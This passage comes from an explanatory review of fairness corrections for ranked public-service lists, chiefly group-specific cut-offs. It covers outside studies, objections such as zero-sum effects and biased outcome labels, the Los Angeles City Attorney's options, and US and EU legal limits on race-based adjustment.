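The objection does limit what we can conclude about the other methods. Resampling and deleting the protected attribute do not aim at recall among the top k, and Zafar's method aims at recall at a different cut-off, so we can infer little from their failures on this measure about how they would do on others. Lamba and colleagues also leave open whether separate cut-offs would work as well for measures that can both rise and fall down a ranking, such as precision within each group. Several divisions of the places might equalise precision, or none might.

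## Do other studies agree, and can agencies use the method?

There is little direct discussion of the 2021 comparison. Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues (2024) cite it in half a sentence of *Aequitas Flow* to support the claim that empirical studies of fairness methods are scarce and often limited in scope. Ghani co-wrote that paper, so even this mention is not independent.

The companion study received more attention, but some of it came from the authors' own university. In a Carnegie Mellon press release, *Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate*, Aupperlee (2021) reported that the adjustments removed disparities "without a loss of accuracy", which is slightly stronger than the study's finding of a negligible loss. Goethals and colleagues used other data to test the study's explanation for the small loss. The best outside evidence comes from researchers who compared the same families of methods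 for their own reasons.

### Independent tests

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets to see whether any method could beat separate cut-offs. Five of the datasets come from a US census survey and are used to predict things like a person's income, commuting time or health insurance coverage. The sixth covers the use of medical care. The researchers combined four standard types of model with five pre-processing and in-processing methods, and trained 50 versions of each combination. Their fairness standard, equalised odds, requires groups to have equal false positive rates as well as equal recall.

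They argued that earlier comparisons had often been unfair to separate cut-offs in two ways. First, a training method might leave a gap of five percentage points between groups, while researchers usually set cut-offs to remove the gap entirely. The training method could then look more accurate only because it had removed less of the gap. Second, researchers often built the competing methods on different base models, so one method could outperform another only because its base model predicted better.

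Cruz and Hardt addressed the second problem with a step they call unprocessing. They took a model trained to be fair and chose the cut-off for each group that gave the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This largely undoes the fairness correction and shows how good the model's scores are. They did this for every model and picked the one with the highest accuracy. They then set a separate cut-off for each group on that model's scores, repeating this for each permitted gap between groups in steps of one percentage point.

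On all six datasets, this single model with separate cut-offs matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Separate cut-offs were the best way to balance the groups, but on three of the five census datasets, the model with the best scores to start from had itself been trained with a fairness method. This may be because some of these methods use more computing time, taking ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

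A theorem that Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 predicts this result. If a model's scores are close to the true probability of the outcome, given everything the data contain about a person, then adjusting its cut-offs is close to the best that any method can do under equalised odds. Roughly, retraining cannot extract more information than the scores already contain, so the only remaining choice is where to set the cut-offs. Woodworth and colleagues constructed exceptions in 2017, but none appeared among the 11,000 models. Hardt had a stake in the result because he helped invent the cut-off method, while Cruz had led the development of FairGBM, one of the methods it was tested against.

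The theorem is less reassuring when data are scarce, because the scores are then likely to be further from optimal. Cruz and Hardt's results were least certain on the medical survey, which has about 49,000 records, while San Jose has fewer than 5,000 properties. Cruz and Hardt's study also had no limit on the number of people selected and measured accuracy over everyone, so it supports the 2021 ranking of methods but provides little evidence of how much precision a short list would lose.

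Their warning about unequal base models applies to the 2021 in-processing result. Zafar's constraint works with classifiers such as logistic regression, whereas the 2021 baseline was the most precise model from a pool that included random forests. The change in model type may partly explain why the disparity in El Salvador grew under the constraint. But Lamba and colleagues found no gain in precision when they added separate cut-offs to the treated models, a test close to the comparison that Cruz and Hardt recommend. This suggests that a weak base model was not the reason the constraint showed no advantage.

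Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, found a similar ranking on synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones. They added enough noise that no individual's data could affect the result much, a guarantee known as differential privacy. They compared eight fairness methods on four datasets at twelve levels of privacy. Post-processing balanced fairness and accuracy better than pre-processing in 73% of matched comparisons and better than in-processing in 79%.

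These percentages make post-processing look somewhat better than it is because they leave out the weakest of the three methods, calibrated equalised odds, which gave uneven results. The two stronger methods also differ from the 2021 procedure. One changes decisions near the boundary, and the other changes some predictions at random. Across all the fairness methods, the gap in recall between groups shrank by 12 percentage points on average, but the gap in overall accuracy grew by 2 points.

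### Objections

One objection is that fairness methods help one group by harming another. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks from five datasets. In tasks with one protected attribute, the share of the disadvantaged group selected for a favourable outcome rose significantly in 64% of cases, while the share of the advantaged group selected fell significantly in 52%. They describe this pattern as zero-sum and warn that it could turn people against fairness policies.

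They propose correcting only the disadvantaged group's predictions and leaving everyone else's unchanged. On average, this raised the share of people selected by 3.3 percentage points over the original models, compared with 2.3 points when they corrected both groups. They consider the difference small, but an agency with a fixed list cannot select more people. In the earlier example of a county with 1,000 people and 50 places, a rise of 3.3 points would require 33 extra places.

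Other critics object that separate cut-offs treat people with the same risk differently. In their Los Angeles study, Rodolfa and colleagues reply that other ways of trading accuracy for fairness do the same, but less visibly. If an agency chooses a fairer but less precise model, someone the more precise model would have selected loses a place. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers a different correction, but it does not tell an agency how much one group should give up for another.

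The procedure could work for a punitive programme, such as fraud detection, if the fairness measure moves in only one direction as the agency goes down a group's ranked list. Recall meets this condition, but precision can both rise and fall, and equalising precision may require the agency to pass over the people at highest risk.

Suppose an agency has 80 places. Group A has 40 people with a 90% risk and 200 with a 50% risk, while everyone in group B has a 60% risk. The agency initially selects A's 40 highest-risk people and 40 people from B, so precision is 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B. If it always selects the highest-risk people in A first, precision in A cannot fall below 0.7, even if A gets all 80 places. To match B's precision of 0.6 with 40 places for each group, the agency would have to select only 10 of A's highest-risk people and 30 of those at 50%. Thirty people with a 90% risk would lose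 their places, and nobody in B would gain one. Baumann's (2025) doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also identifies cases in which fairness constraints leave some subgroups much worse off.

An agency must also know which group each person belongs to. In Los Angeles, people whose race was unknown were under-represented among the 150 with the highest scores, and an agency cannot assign them to a racial group. Ghani has listed estimated group membership as a question for future work.

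Separate cut-offs cannot correct a biased outcome variable either. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups need help, but official records capture all the cases in group A and only half of those in group B. Equal recall of 20% then means reaching 20 recorded cases in A and 10 in B, and the audit would show no disparity. If heavy policing instead inflates one group's recorded outcomes, separate cut-offs give that group more places than its actual need justifies.

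Fair outcomes also depend on how staff use the list. They may contact some people sooner than others, and a service may suit one group better. In the 2022 slides *Do we have to sacrifice accuracy in order to be fair?*, Ghani listed the idea that a fair model guarantees fair outcomes as a common belief.

A successful programme can also make fairness harder to measure. If outreach keeps someone out of jail, the model's prediction that they would go to jail is recorded as a false positive, even though it may have been right. An agency that recalculates its cut-offs from those records will underestimate how well the model identifies need in the groups that benefit most. Rodolfa and colleagues recommend using methods from programme evaluation to estimate what would have happened without help.

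### Los Angeles and the use of fairness tools

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office largely avoided this measurement problem. It would use its social service plans only if a person faced a new case, so the plans could not prevent the event that the model predicted. A recorded case was also a more suitable outcome to predict, because the office was trying to anticipate its own future cases rather than measure criminality.

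The researchers gave the office a set of options, which Ghani later labelled efficiency, equality and equity. The last column of the table shows how long the list would need to be if the office kept the 150 highest-scoring people and added others to meet the fairness goal.

| Option | Rule | Precision with 150 places | Places needed if nobody loses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Highest scores | 72.7% | 150 |
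| Equality | Equal recall in every group | 70.7% | 218 |
| Equity | Recall in proportion to each group's base rate | 70.7% | 228 |

With 150 places, either fairness option would mean about three fewer correct picks. That loss is larger than in any of the four problems in the companion study, but it comes from a single cohort. Avoiding losses for anyone would require roughly 50% more work.

Both fairness options add many more Hispanic people to the list, who were under-represented on the unadjusted one. Equal recall also reduces the number of Black people on the list, while the equity option keeps it about the same because Black people in the data had a higher rate of new cases. The equity option aims to narrow existing gaps between groups over time, which assumes that the programme works equally well for everyone. Rodolfa and colleagues say this assumption needs testing.

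They treat the choice between these options as a policy judgement. They discussed it with the office at length but do not report which option the office chose. In early 2020, the office was implementing the system internally and still exploring how to use the models in its work. Los Angeles is therefore a good example of how to present the choice to officials, but not evidence that separate cut-offs work in daily use.

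Ghani made a similar point in Aupperlee's press release, saying that "off-the-shelf systems won't work" and that people have to deliberately design systems to be fair.

Software for making such corrections is now easier to find. The original Aequitas toolkit only measured disparities, but the 2024 version that Jesus and colleagues describe supports 15 bias reduction methods from all three families. One of their example charts compares thresholding with resampling and FairGBM.

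However, developers seem to use post-processing less than the other approaches. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 public code repositories that use fairness libraries and looked more closely at the 60 with a practical purpose. In-processing accounted for 44.8% of the mitigation approaches, pre-processing for 37.9% and post-processing for 17.2%. It is unclear what total these percentages are based on, and the study's counts by use case give slightly different proportions, but post-processing is the least common in both. Public repositories include many student and research projects, while government agencies often keep their code private, so the survey is weak evidence about what agencies do.

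### What the law allows

In the United States, the legal risk depends mainly on which groups receive separate cut-offs. If an agency sets them by race, a person's race can decide whether they get a place. Under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, a government body that classifies people by race must show that doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts apply this test, called strict scrutiny, even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act also prohibits racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money.

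Rodolfa and colleagues reported in 2020 that legal scholars disagreed about *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about a city that discarded the results of a promotion exam because they differed by race. Some thought the ruling might forbid adjusting an algorithm's results by race. Others thought the harm lay in withdrawing a benefit that people had already earned, so an agency could still change how it makes future decisions.

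The Supreme Court has since made the first view more plausible. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it struck down race-conscious university admissions and recognised very few acceptable reasons for racial classifications. One is to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. A general wish to equalise a model's recall would probably not qualify. In July 2025, the Justice Department told recipients of federal funds that allocating resources by race is unlawful except in rare cases. This guidance does not bind courts, but the department helps enforce Title VI.

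The Supreme Court has not ruled on separate cut-offs for risk scores, but a US agency that set them by race would face a serious risk of losing in court unless it could document past illegal discrimination and show that the cut-offs were a narrow remedy for it. Among the four problems, this legal risk affects only Johnson County's racial comparison, where the alternatives also did badly. The county could still measure recall by race and look for better data or services, because measuring a disparity does not decide who gets help.

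Neighbourhood income is much easier to defend. Courts generally require only a rational connection between an income-based rule and a legitimate public purpose, and San Jose could argue that it wants to protect tenants in poorer areas as well as it protects tenants elsewhere. But the city would need to choose income for that reason. If it used income as a substitute for race, a court could treat the rule as intentional racial discrimination, and the 2025 guidance warns against such proxies.

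The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. EU and national equality law still determines whether an agency may apply different cut-offs to different ethnic groups.
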